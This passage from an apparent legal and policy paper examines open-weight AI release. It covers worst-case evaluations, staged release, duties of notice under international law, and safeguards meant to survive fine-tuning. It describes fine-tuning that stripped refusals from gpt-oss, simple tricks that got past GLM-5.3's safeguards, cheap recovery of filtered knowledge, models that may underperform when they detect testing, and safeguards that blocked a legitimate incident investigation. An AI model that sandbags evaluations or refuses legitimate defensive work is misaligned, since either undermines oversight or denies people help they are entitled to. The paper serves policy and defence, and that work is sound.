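OpenAI ran a worst-case evaluation before publishing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, criticised recent open releases for reporting only how often the model refused unsafe requests. They trained a nearly finished copy of the larger gpt-oss model first to stop refusing and then to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model to be nowhere near highly capable of it.

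The study assumed a skilled attacker with specialist data, good technical infrastructure and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not train a similar model from scratch. It compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already placed o3 below "High", a level defined in the company's safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats.

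The further training reduced refusals almost to zero while preserving the model's general abilities. On one set of long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so a regulator could not have judged from that score what the model knew. After the training, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

The modified model was weaker at practical laboratory problems. It remained below the expert baseline at finding mistakes in experimental procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that. It beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge (things that experienced scientists know but rarely write down) and did worse than o3 on the other three biology tests. On four more tests, run with help from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the modified model did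 about as well as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Compared with the other open-weight models, it was level or slightly ahead on most of OpenAI's own biology tests. It was clearly ahead on one, a new troubleshooting test based on 52 laboratory procedures that experts had used themselves and that were not available online.

The training made little difference in cybersecurity. The researchers used 264 hacking puzzles like those in student competitions. The model's score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model failed completely unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning promising approaches, not from a lack of hacking knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that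 the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker studying a private copy of the software might manage that many, but someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed probably could not.

OpenAI says these findings contributed to its decision to publish, along with its view that gpt-oss added little to the risk from models already available.

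Wallace and colleagues acknowledge many of the study's limits. Their training data was fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were simple, and they did not restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for the dangerous task, and some had error margins of several points. The researchers also did not modify the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them.

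A government would also have reason for caution because the company that wanted to publish the model designed the tests, ran most of them and interpreted the results. SecureBio's involvement reduces this concern, but only for biology. Still, the study shows that a large developer can do a worst-case evaluation before release, and that such an evaluation can reveal things a test of the released model would miss.

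### Kimi K3 and the eleven days before its weights were due

The cybersecurity results quickly became outdated. Moonshot AI, a company based in Beijing, released its model Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026, with the weights due by 27 July. On 23 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, published the results of a joint evaluation in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

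The first test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get toward turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June, scored 24%. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets attackers run any code they choose on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the most cyber-capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

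For the second test, the agencies gave Kimi K3 initial access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and had it work through a 32-step attack, which they estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

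Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out offensive operations. The agencies had switched off the US models' protections that ordinary users face. The scores therefore compare what the models can do, not how easily a member of the public could get them to do it.

The agencies called the assessment preliminary, and some of the evidence is limited. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, they ran only a selection of their cyber tests and based their estimate of its overall cyber capability on the 41 ExploitBench tasks alone. By a standard statistical calculation, one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate below 1% or above 40%. The test was easier than a real attack because the simulated network had no defenders and deliberately included a route for the attack, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. However, the agencies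 describe no attempt to improve the model by further training, so their scores may be well below what an attacker could achieve with the weights.

According to TechInformed, a technology news site, Moonshot later released the weights under its own custom licence.

### What the state of origin knew by 23 July

China is the state of origin here, and from 23 July its government would have struggled to argue that it could not have known about the danger. Two governments had published specific results about a named model four days before the weights were due. Chinese officials would have had reason to check those results, since they might reasonably have suspected British and American agencies of exaggerating the dangers of a Chinese product. China was also better placed to check them than anyone else because the developer was in Beijing.

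Whether the state should have known earlier depends on what it could have found out. GLM-5.2 had already reached step 11 on average in the same simulated network, so an informed official would have expected a stronger successor to get further. Kimi K3 was available from 16 July, and the foreign agencies needed only a week to publish their findings, so Chinese officials probably had time to run their own tests. If they already had good test results, they may have learned little from the report.

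Foreign testing would not have fulfilled China's duty to carry out its own assessment. In the San Juan judgment, the International Court of Justice said that Costa Rica, which was building the road, had the duty to assess it, not Nicaragua, which might suffer from it. China could have used the British and American results as evidence in its assessment, but it could not have blamed the two agencies for leaving out biology.

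It is less clear what the results required China to do. In the tests, the model was well behind the leading closed models and succeeded in one of ten attempts against an undefended network. That does not prove that publishing the weights would cause significant harm abroad. But many small organisations are badly defended, and an attacker with the weights can repeat an attempt cheaply. The results seem sufficient to trigger a full assessment, including a worst-case evaluation of the model after modification. Four days was probably too short for that, so a careful government would have asked Moonshot to postpone releasing the weights during the assessment. If the tests had then gone badly, Moonshot could have kept the hosted service running without releasing the weights.

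The duty would also apply to Moonshot's later models, just as Costa Rica, after losing its case, still had to assess any further roadworks that carried a risk of significant harm.

### Objections to mandatory testing

One objection is that existing tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the Mila research institute in Canada, made this point to the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026. Zhang quotes his testimony and gives an example from the same month. After extensive evaluation, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

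This is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof, but testing is still worthwhile because a bad result is informative and due diligence never required certainty. If the testers tried only a few modifications, government officials should want a score well below the level they would consider dangerous. Tests can also overstate what a model can do. OpenAI had to block websites that contained solutions to its hacking puzzles, since a model with a browser could otherwise have looked up the answers.

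A more recent worry is that models may recognise when they are being tested and perform below their ability, which would make them look safer than they are. A worst-case evaluation offers some protection, because testers train the model to succeed at the task instead of relying on its ordinary behaviour. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning or other changes brought out harmful capabilities in models that had seemed relatively safe as released. The protection is incomplete because training can't reinforce an ability that the model never displays during the process. Testers should therefore be suspicious of a model that is excellent at ordinary biology but oddly poor at the dangerous parts.

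Small developers may be unable to pay for these tests. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and a university laboratory could not spend that much on testing. The two-step structure helps most small developers, because a model that presents no significant risk needs no full assessment. The guidelines that Argentina cited in *Pulp Mills* also call for only as much detail as the likely effects justify. A developer that can afford to train one of the most capable models can usually afford to test it. The difficult case is a small team that takes someone else's powerful open-weight model and makes it much better at something dangerous. The original developer's worst-case evaluation ought to have covered that possibility. If it did not, the state could pay for the new test.

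The most serious objection is that test results cannot settle whether to release a model unless someone has said which result would stop the release. Many large developers have policies that require stronger safeguards or restricted access after a dangerous score, but Zhang notes that nobody knows whether developers would follow them under pressure. Governments have recognised that withholding weights is one of the strongest safeguards available, but Zhang finds no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it.

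International law does not supply the missing threshold. An impact assessment informs a decision but does not dictate it, and the International Law Commission says that states likely to suffer harm have no right to veto a project. Uruguay's regulator found that the river already contained too much phosphorus and nitrogen, but approved the mill on condition that any increase above the standard was offset. Such a condition can work for a mill because the regulator can enforce it for years, whereas the developer of an open-weight model would have to meet every condition before publication.

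Even without a threshold, a test has some legal effect because it creates a record of what the state knew, and a confirmed risk of significant harm brings further duties, including taking measures to prevent it. But if officials choose the threshold after seeing the score, they will be under pressure to set it just above that score, especially when the developer is a national champion. A state that took its duty seriously would announce before testing what level of performance, and under what kind of modification, would prevent publication of the weights.

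## Staged release and the benefits of openness

Staged release gives a government with ambiguous test results an option between banning an open-weight model and allowing its immediate publication. The developer gives access in steps, starting with a few chosen testers and ending with weights that anyone can download. In 2019 OpenAI published its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. Developers now more often stage the release of a single model by gradually giving more people access.

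### Four steps from closed to open

At the most closed step, the developer lets organisations it trusts use the model under agreed conditions, usually on the developer's own servers. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* describes a programme of this kind, meant to give defenders the company's most capable models first. Vetted expert testers can check whether a model that scores well on tests also does well at real work, but there are too few of them to show how the public would try to misuse it. If they find a problem, the developer can retrain the model before anyone else uses it, or cancel the launch.

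Hosted access lets ordinary customers use the model, and the developer can see what they ask for and which tricks get past the safeguards. Outsiders can also run their own tests, as British and American agencies did with Kimi K3 in the days before its weights were due for release. The developer can still correct the model for every user or switch it off, although it cannot take back attack code the model has already written for someone. Hosted access reveals little about what the model could do after fine-tuning, unless the developer gives evaluators special permission to modify it.

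In a gated download, the developer gives the model's weights only to people who identify themselves and accept conditions. Researchers can then study the model's internal workings and see what fine-tuning does to its safeguards. The developer can send them a corrected version and demand that they delete the old one, but it has no good way to check that they did. A single dishonest recipient can also defeat the gate by sharing the weights. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted them online.

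Once a model's weights are unrestricted, many more people can examine it, but the developer cannot monitor how they use it or correct or withdraw their copies. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, recommends that developers open a model further only when there is credible evidence that they can control the risks.

### What waiting is worth

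Information from an early stage is useful only if it can still change the decision. Suppose, using invented figures, that officials think there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous ability nobody has noticed. If it does, a month of hosted access would have a 50% chance of revealing the ability, and publishing the model would cause $2 billion of harm. If officials would stop the release on discovering the ability, the month is worth 0.05 × 0.5 × $2 billion, or $50 million, minus the cost of the delay. A fixed publication date eliminates this benefit if the developer will publish whatever the testers find.

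Defenders can benefit from the delay that a staged release creates. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that their employer, Anthropic, gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models. Closed models also tend to gain new hacking skills some months before open-weight ones, which gives defenders a further head start, though the UK's AISI finds that this gap has narrowed.

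After a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix and every user has to install it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days before it publishes the details. A release stage of two or three weeks will therefore do little for organisations that are slow to install fixes.

Publishing the weights is irreversible, however long the earlier stages last. If a developer waits six months and finds no reason to change the model, the published weights will be as dangerous as they would have been on the first day, except that some potential targets will be better protected.

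### GLM-5.3

The fullest recent example is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, announced on 14 August 2026. Z.ai made it by training GLM-5.2 further, and writes in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" during this training. Z.ai reports that the score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. This was still well below the 78.0% it listed for Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations.

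In its launch post, Z.ai acknowledged "clear dual-use risks" and promised "a staged approach to release", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Selected security partners would evaluate the model in controlled settings, and full access would follow in two weeks. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai also planned to add more launch partners over time and reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. The company had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work.

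Hosted access came next. While the weights were still pending, the education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* that the model was already available by subscription and through a paid API.

Z.ai announced the weights on the evening of 28 August, two weeks after the launch, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The company said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's cyber abilities. *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian technology firm noze, dates the files to 25 August. By 2 September, people had downloaded the main version 94,403 times and one set of compressed versions, which volunteers had made for less powerful hardware, another 74,544 times. Z.ai's model card has since shown 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions.

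The delay was an advance on earlier practice. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai also conceded, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), that it will not be able to control how people modify or use the model once the weights are public.

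But much of the outside evidence arrived too late for Z.ai to act on. CAISI, the US testing body, published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that finding, though it also acknowledged that the model could help defenders. In October, the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超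 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

A hosted stage is a good time to discover that simple tricks defeat a model's refusals. If Z.ai had learned this in August, from its partners or a foreign agency, it could have retrained the model or withheld the weights, although two weeks left little time for either.

Some of the protections also stopped working when the last stage began. The systems that screen requests and monitor the model run alongside it on Z.ai's servers, so anyone with a private copy can leave them out. The rule that reserves sensitive functions for verified users applies only to customers of the hosted service. The licence's one added condition, a security review by Z.ai, applies only to companies with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to sell access to the model. Those are the large cloud providers, which are not the most likely attackers. Z.ai released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash,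 under a standard licence without that condition, and by early September it had almost five times as many downloads as the larger model. A government overseeing the release would want to know whether Flash had been through the same evaluation.

DeepLearning.AI's article suggests that the alarm over such models may be greater than the threat warrants, and cites Kimi K3's limited results in the British and American tests. But GLM-5.3 scored far higher than Kimi K3 on the same benchmark, according to Z.ai's figures, so Kimi K3's results are weak evidence about the newer model.

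It also matters legally who decided on the delay. Z.ai presented it as the company's own choice. If Chinese officials neither saw the partners' findings nor had the power to extend the two weeks, China was relying on the company's good judgement and would have had no remedy if the company had judged badly.

### Whom to notify when anyone could be a target

Foreign governments had to find out about GLM-5.3 for themselves. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles require more of the state of origin. Besides giving notice and waiting up to six months, it must send the states likely to be affected its risk assessment and the technical information behind it, under Article 8. If any of these states asks for consultations, Article 9 requires them, to find preventive measures that all the states can accept. If the talks fail, the state of origin may still go ahead, but it must take the others'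 interests into account.

These duties would be easier to meet with a staged release than with a single launch. Most of the irreversible danger comes with the weights, so a government could allow hosted access first and treat publishing the weights as the decision that requires consulting other states. It could notify them when the vetted testers report and consult them while the model is hosted. Foreign agencies could then test the model instead of arguing over a document. The six months are a maximum, and the Commission left states to agree on a reasonable consultation period. For a model, six to eight weeks seems more sensible than the full six months or the two weeks that Z.ai allowed.

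Deciding who should receive the notice is harder. The articles apply whether or not the states share a border, but giving notice depends on the state of origin being able to identify the states at risk. A model that writes attacks on a popular web browser endangers every country, because people everywhere use that browser.

It is hard to believe that the Commission meant to excuse the state of origin from notifying anyone when a risk is spread so widely that arguably no particular state is "likely" to be affected. That would reward states for spreading risk. But individual negotiations with more than 190 governments would be unworkable, and any one of them could slow the process for the rest.

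A more practical arrangement would give different recipients different amounts of detail. Every government could receive a short notice with the model's general abilities, the planned release date for the weights and an address for objections. The agencies that handle computer emergencies could learn which kinds of system are most exposed. Full test results and access for testing could go to government institutes able to use them, on condition that they share their conclusions with countries that have no institute. The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents is a partial precedent. Under it, a state can send its warning through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which passes it on to other states that may be affected. However, the convention deals with accidents that have already happened. No comparable body exists for AI, so for now the state of origin would have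 to send the notices itself.

Telling every government has a drawback, because some run hacking operations and would use the notice to find targets. This is a good reason to send details of individual flaws only to the people who can fix them. Z.ai published a disclosure ledger at launch covering 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The ledger helps the maintainers of those projects, but foreign governments cannot learn from it what the model will be able to do to other software.

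Under Article 11, a state that has not been notified of an activity can request notification if it has reasonable grounds to think the activity puts it at risk, and it must document those grounds. If consultations follow, it can ask the state of origin to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, to suspend the activity for a reasonable time. A foreign institute that had tested the hosted version of a model could supply the documentation, but the request would have to arrive before the weights were released.

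### What openness is good for

The benefits of open weights also enter the legal analysis through consultation, because Article 9 directs states to seek an equitable balance of interests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), which Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, sets out most of the benefits that supporters claim.

Research is the most direct benefit of openness. Scientists studying how a model arrives at its answers often need to examine its parameters, which a hosted service does not show them. With open weights, other groups can repeat published experiments on exactly the same model, even after the developer has moved on to a new one, though they cannot repeat the training without the data and code. Outsiders can also check the developer's claims about its model without asking permission. Some of this scrutiny is possible through hosted access,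 as the Kimi K3 tests showed, but the developer can restrict a hosted service or change it halfway through a study.

Open weights also let people keep their data on their own machines. A hospital can use a model without sending patient records to a foreign company, and a clinic with a poor internet connection can run one offline. People can adapt the model to a language or profession that its developer did not consider worth serving. Hosted services sometimes allow fine-tuning too, but the developer decides what kind and at what price.

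There is good anecdotal evidence that open weights help defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Axios reports that safeguards on leading American models blocked requests for help with the investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. The investigators had to handle malicious material to understand the attack, and a filter that checks only the request cannot easily distinguish them from the attacker. Engineers at the web-hosting company Vercel tried GLM-5.3 as a tool for finding bugs, and the company's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, expected the model's low cost to make it a boon for defensive work.

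The Hugging Face case also shows the danger of depending on a few firms. A government or company that relies on a hosted model can lose access if the developer changes its policy, raises its price or gets into a political dispute. Nobody can take away a downloaded model, which protects a hospital that relies on its copy but also prevents the developer from withdrawing a criminal's copy.

The size of these benefits is much less certain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models, so they relied on evidence from related fields. One study they cite estimated that open science is worth €65–95 billion a year to the European Union's economy, and another that open-source software contributes about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. These figures suggest that openness can be very valuable, but neither isolates AI. Nobody knows how much of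 the value would remain if people had only hosted access or a gated download. Gated download would probably preserve much of the research benefit. It would do less for clinics or small firms that cannot get through an application process, and even less for people in countries whose citizens the developer declines to approve.

### Weighing the interests under Article 10

Article 10 lists six factors for finding an equitable balance. The list is open-ended, and the Commission did not rank the factors. They are meant to help states agree on preventive measures, so an activity's usefulness does not create a right to cause significant harm abroad.

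The first factor in the article is the degree of risk and the means available to prevent, reduce or repair the harm. This favours caution for open weights, since repair may be impossible. Another factor is the risk to the environment, which would matter mainly if someone used a model to attack a chemical plant or release a pathogen that spreads among animals.

The next consideration is the importance of the activity, meaning its social, economic and technical advantages for the state of origin, weighed against the potential harm to the other state. A literal reading undercounts the benefits of open weights, because many go to people abroad. A Kenyan software company that runs a Chinese model on its own computers benefits from the release, even though the release may also harm Kenya. The list is not exhaustive, so states could count such gains too, and probably should. But one state's gains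 do not cancel another's losses. Kenya might welcome a release that a country with old hospital computers and few AI companies would rather postpone.

States' willingness to share the burden of prevention also matters. Britain and the United States contributed by testing Kimi K3 with their own staff, and other states could offer secure computers or biology specialists. A state that demanded months of extra testing but refused to help would have a weaker claim.

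Article 10 then compares the activity's economic viability with the costs of prevention and with the possibility of doing it elsewhere or by other means, or of replacing it. A few more weeks of staging would rarely ruin a company that was already selling hosted access, as Z.ai was. Hosted access and gated download are also "other means" of achieving many, but not all, of the same benefits.

The commentary on Article 10 explains the "elsewhere" factor with examples of safer substitutes, such as replacing a dangerous chemical or a piece of machinery. Moving a factory away from a border can protect the neighbours, but a model is equally dangerous whichever country the developer publishes it from. The factor therefore does not support an argument a government might make against insisting on staging, that the developer would move and publish from another country. Article 10 does not mention the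 separate marginal-risk argument that other developers already offer similar models.

The last factor is the standard of prevention that the affected state applies to comparable activities, along with regional and international practice. A state that lets its own companies publish equally capable weights without notice is poorly placed to demand two months' notice from China. The Commission reasoned that it may be unfair to hold the state of origin to a much higher standard than the complaining state observes at home. It did not treat this as conclusive, and said that a highly developed state of origin with stricter rules of its own may have to follow them. When a release affects every country, the state of origin also cannot use one complainant's lax standards to answer a complaint from a state that has been careful.

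### Releasing without stages

A state might reasonably allow immediate publication of even a capable model. A vetted programme helps the organisations the developer chooses, which are likely to be large and well connected. The volunteer who maintains widely used software and the two-person IT team at a rural hospital have to wait, although they may need the help most. Gatekeepers also make mistakes, as Hugging Face discovered during an emergency. Waiting may reveal little, since several of the most revealing tests of GLM-5.3 came after its weights were public. The law also does not require staged release. A government that has seen a rigorous worst-case evaluation with results far below the level it considers dangerous could fairly say that it has taken proper care.

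That argument is persuasive when the margin is wide. It is weaker for a model close to the danger level, partly because staging need not exclude small defenders. At launch, Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects with a GLM model at their maintainers' request, so volunteers could get some help before the weights appeared. The hospital that must keep its records on site has to wait, but a few weeks' delay harms it much less than never having the model. The late tests of GLM-5.3 are also a poor reason to abandon staging, because the British and American agencies needed only a week with the hosted Kimi K3 to produce a useful preliminary assessment. With a longer hosted stage, or an invitation to test before the launch, they might well have reported on GLM-5.3 in time.

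Attackers can also use a new model faster than defenders can. An attacker needs only one working flaw and can start on the day of release, while defenders have to find the flaw, fix it and persuade thousands of users to install the fix. A government that delays publication too long can lift the delay as soon as it sees the mistake, but it cannot recall weights that were published too early. A government that skips the stages should therefore be able to point to a worst-case evaluation that left plenty of room for error. This would have been difficult for GLM-5.3 in mid-August, when its own developer was reporting that the model's hacking skills had grown faster than expected.

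## Safeguards that survive modification of the weights

If a model's test results are worrying, the developer can try to make it safer before publishing it. People who download the model can leave out the systems that screen a hosted model's requests, so lasting protection has to be in the weights. A tamper-resistant safeguard is a protection built into the weights and meant to survive later modification. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make undoing it expensive. How expensive they can make it matters legally because due diligence requires only reasonably available means.

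### What each safeguard changes in the model

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In refusal training, which comes later, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it turns down similar requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place.

Unlearning is an attempt to remove the knowledge itself after pretraining. In one widely used method, the developer trains the model so that text on a hazardous subject produces scrambled internal activity, while text on other subjects produces the same activity as before. The model then answers hazardous questions badly, but it may still hold the knowledge in a form that ordinary questions don't reveal. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude that a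 capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it.

Developers can also train a model to resist later modification, for example by simulating attacks during training and adjusting the weights until the attacks work less well. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) applies this idea to capabilities that a model lacks but a user might try to add. Several groups published methods for resisting modification in 2024, and outside testers soon broke them. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no safeguard added after pretraining that had lasted more than several hundred steps of fine-tuning in tests by outsiders, where each step adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples. The more durable methods tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

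In data filtering, the developer removes text about a hazardous subject from the training data before pretraining the model.

A suppressed capability is easier to restore than one the model never learned, because the weights still contain most of what it needs. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research that describes the effect of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over the model's existing abilities. An attacker may need very few examples to remove that wrapper, whereas teaching the model a subject it never learned takes suitable texts and more computing. Rathi and Radford saw this difference when they fine-tuned models on medical text. A model that had unlearned medicine started out worse than models trained on filtered data but improved steeply almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually.

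### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

O'Brien and colleagues, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested filtering training data by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one on unfiltered data. For the others, they searched the documents for terms typical of hazardous biology. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two such terms, 8–9% of the total. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a small AI classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering with the classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

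The researchers measured hazardous knowledge by proxy with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of harmless questions on subjects related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, against 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The researchers detected no loss from filtering on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

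They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on scientific text about hazardous biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles unrelated to weapons. This quickly undid the safeguards added after pretraining but did not restore the hazardous knowledge in the filtered models. Someone adapting a model for office work could therefore remove a post-training safeguard by accident.

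O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker who already had suitable data could reverse this filter with less than $100 of computing.

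The data may be the greater obstacle. The WMDP tests and accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to create, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a truly dangerous collection would be harder to assemble. They did not measure how much an attacker could achieve with a smaller or cheaper one. Tse and colleagues point out that the obstacle also has to stop everyone, because a single capable team could restore the knowledge and post the resulting model for people with no technical skill.

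Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that removing information does not guarantee slow recovery and that the advantage measured on the *Deep Ignorance* models can vanish under different conditions. The original experiment is still good evidence that filtering beats the alternatives against the attacks tested, but it is much weaker evidence about other attacks.

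### Stronger filters, suppression and removable modules

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. A news story about farming may contain one sentence on a disease, and a document filter must either remove the whole story or keep the sentence. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, it predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models, which is encouraging because the models that worry governments are far larger than any in these experiments. An attacker needed 13 times as much medical text to restore medical ability in the token-filtered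 model as in one that had unlearned medicine.

Glarou and Jaggi reported a further improvement in *DETER* (November 2026). They also filtered medical documents out of the training data, but at regular intervals during pretraining they used some of those documents to adjust the weights so that the model predicted them less well, making it worse at medicine. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, restoring medical performance took 20 times as much fine-tuning as after filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so this method too seems to work better in larger models. The attacker still needed only 2.09 million tokens, about as much text as 20 novels. The suppression also made the model somewhat worse at biology, the nearest subject that the researchers wanted to keep.

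Another approach is to let the model learn the hazardous subject, but only in a part that the developer can delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and directed what it learned about biology into designated parts of the network. After they deleted those parts, restoring the knowledge took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after unlearning and 85–92 million after filtering. The method is about as durable as filtering but tolerates labelling mistakes better, because unlabelled hazardous text still tends to affect mainly the designated parts. Such mistakes are common. Shilov and colleagues note that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, more than half of the documents it flags are harmless.

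Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked almost as well as filtering. A developer could train one model, offer the full version to vetted laboratories through a hosted service, and publish the weights without the virology module. That would preserve more of the benefits of openness than withholding the whole model. But Roland and colleagues tested whether the removed capabilities could be recovered using only about half a million tokens, and they expect an attacker with much more data or computing power to restore some of them.

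The results for specialised biological models are the least encouraging. Protein language models learn from protein sequences instead of text, and scientists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained such models with and without viral proteins in the data. In their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, leaving out viral proteins clearly weakened predictions about viruses and had almost no effect on predictions about other proteins. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing, though the cost rose with model size.

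### What filtering does not cover

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models on 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. Adding a post-training safeguard made the models worse at using the summaries, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both supplied the summaries and fine-tuned the models.

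This may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves. The danger is greater if the model can explain the paper to a novice or search the web for the information it lacks. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, so a model that lacks knowledge of a field may also search it poorly. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

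Filtering also seems better suited to biology than to hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents, but poorly for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Much of hacking is ordinary programming and patient problem-solving, which a model learns from vast amounts of harmless material. Removing that material would make the model much less useful to legitimate programmers, including those who defend networks. A hacking filter would also not affect the poor time management and misuse of tools that limited gpt-oss's performance in OpenAI's simulated networks.

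Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering training data is useful for limiting cyber skills. Roland and colleagues trained a cybersecurity module on research papers and showed that a developer can keep a model ignorant of that literature. They did not test whether the model became worse at breaking into computers, so their work leaves the question open. Even in biology, success depends on how the developer filters the data. Casper and colleagues report that one version of filtering was ineffective when OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss.

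### Durability figures that mislead

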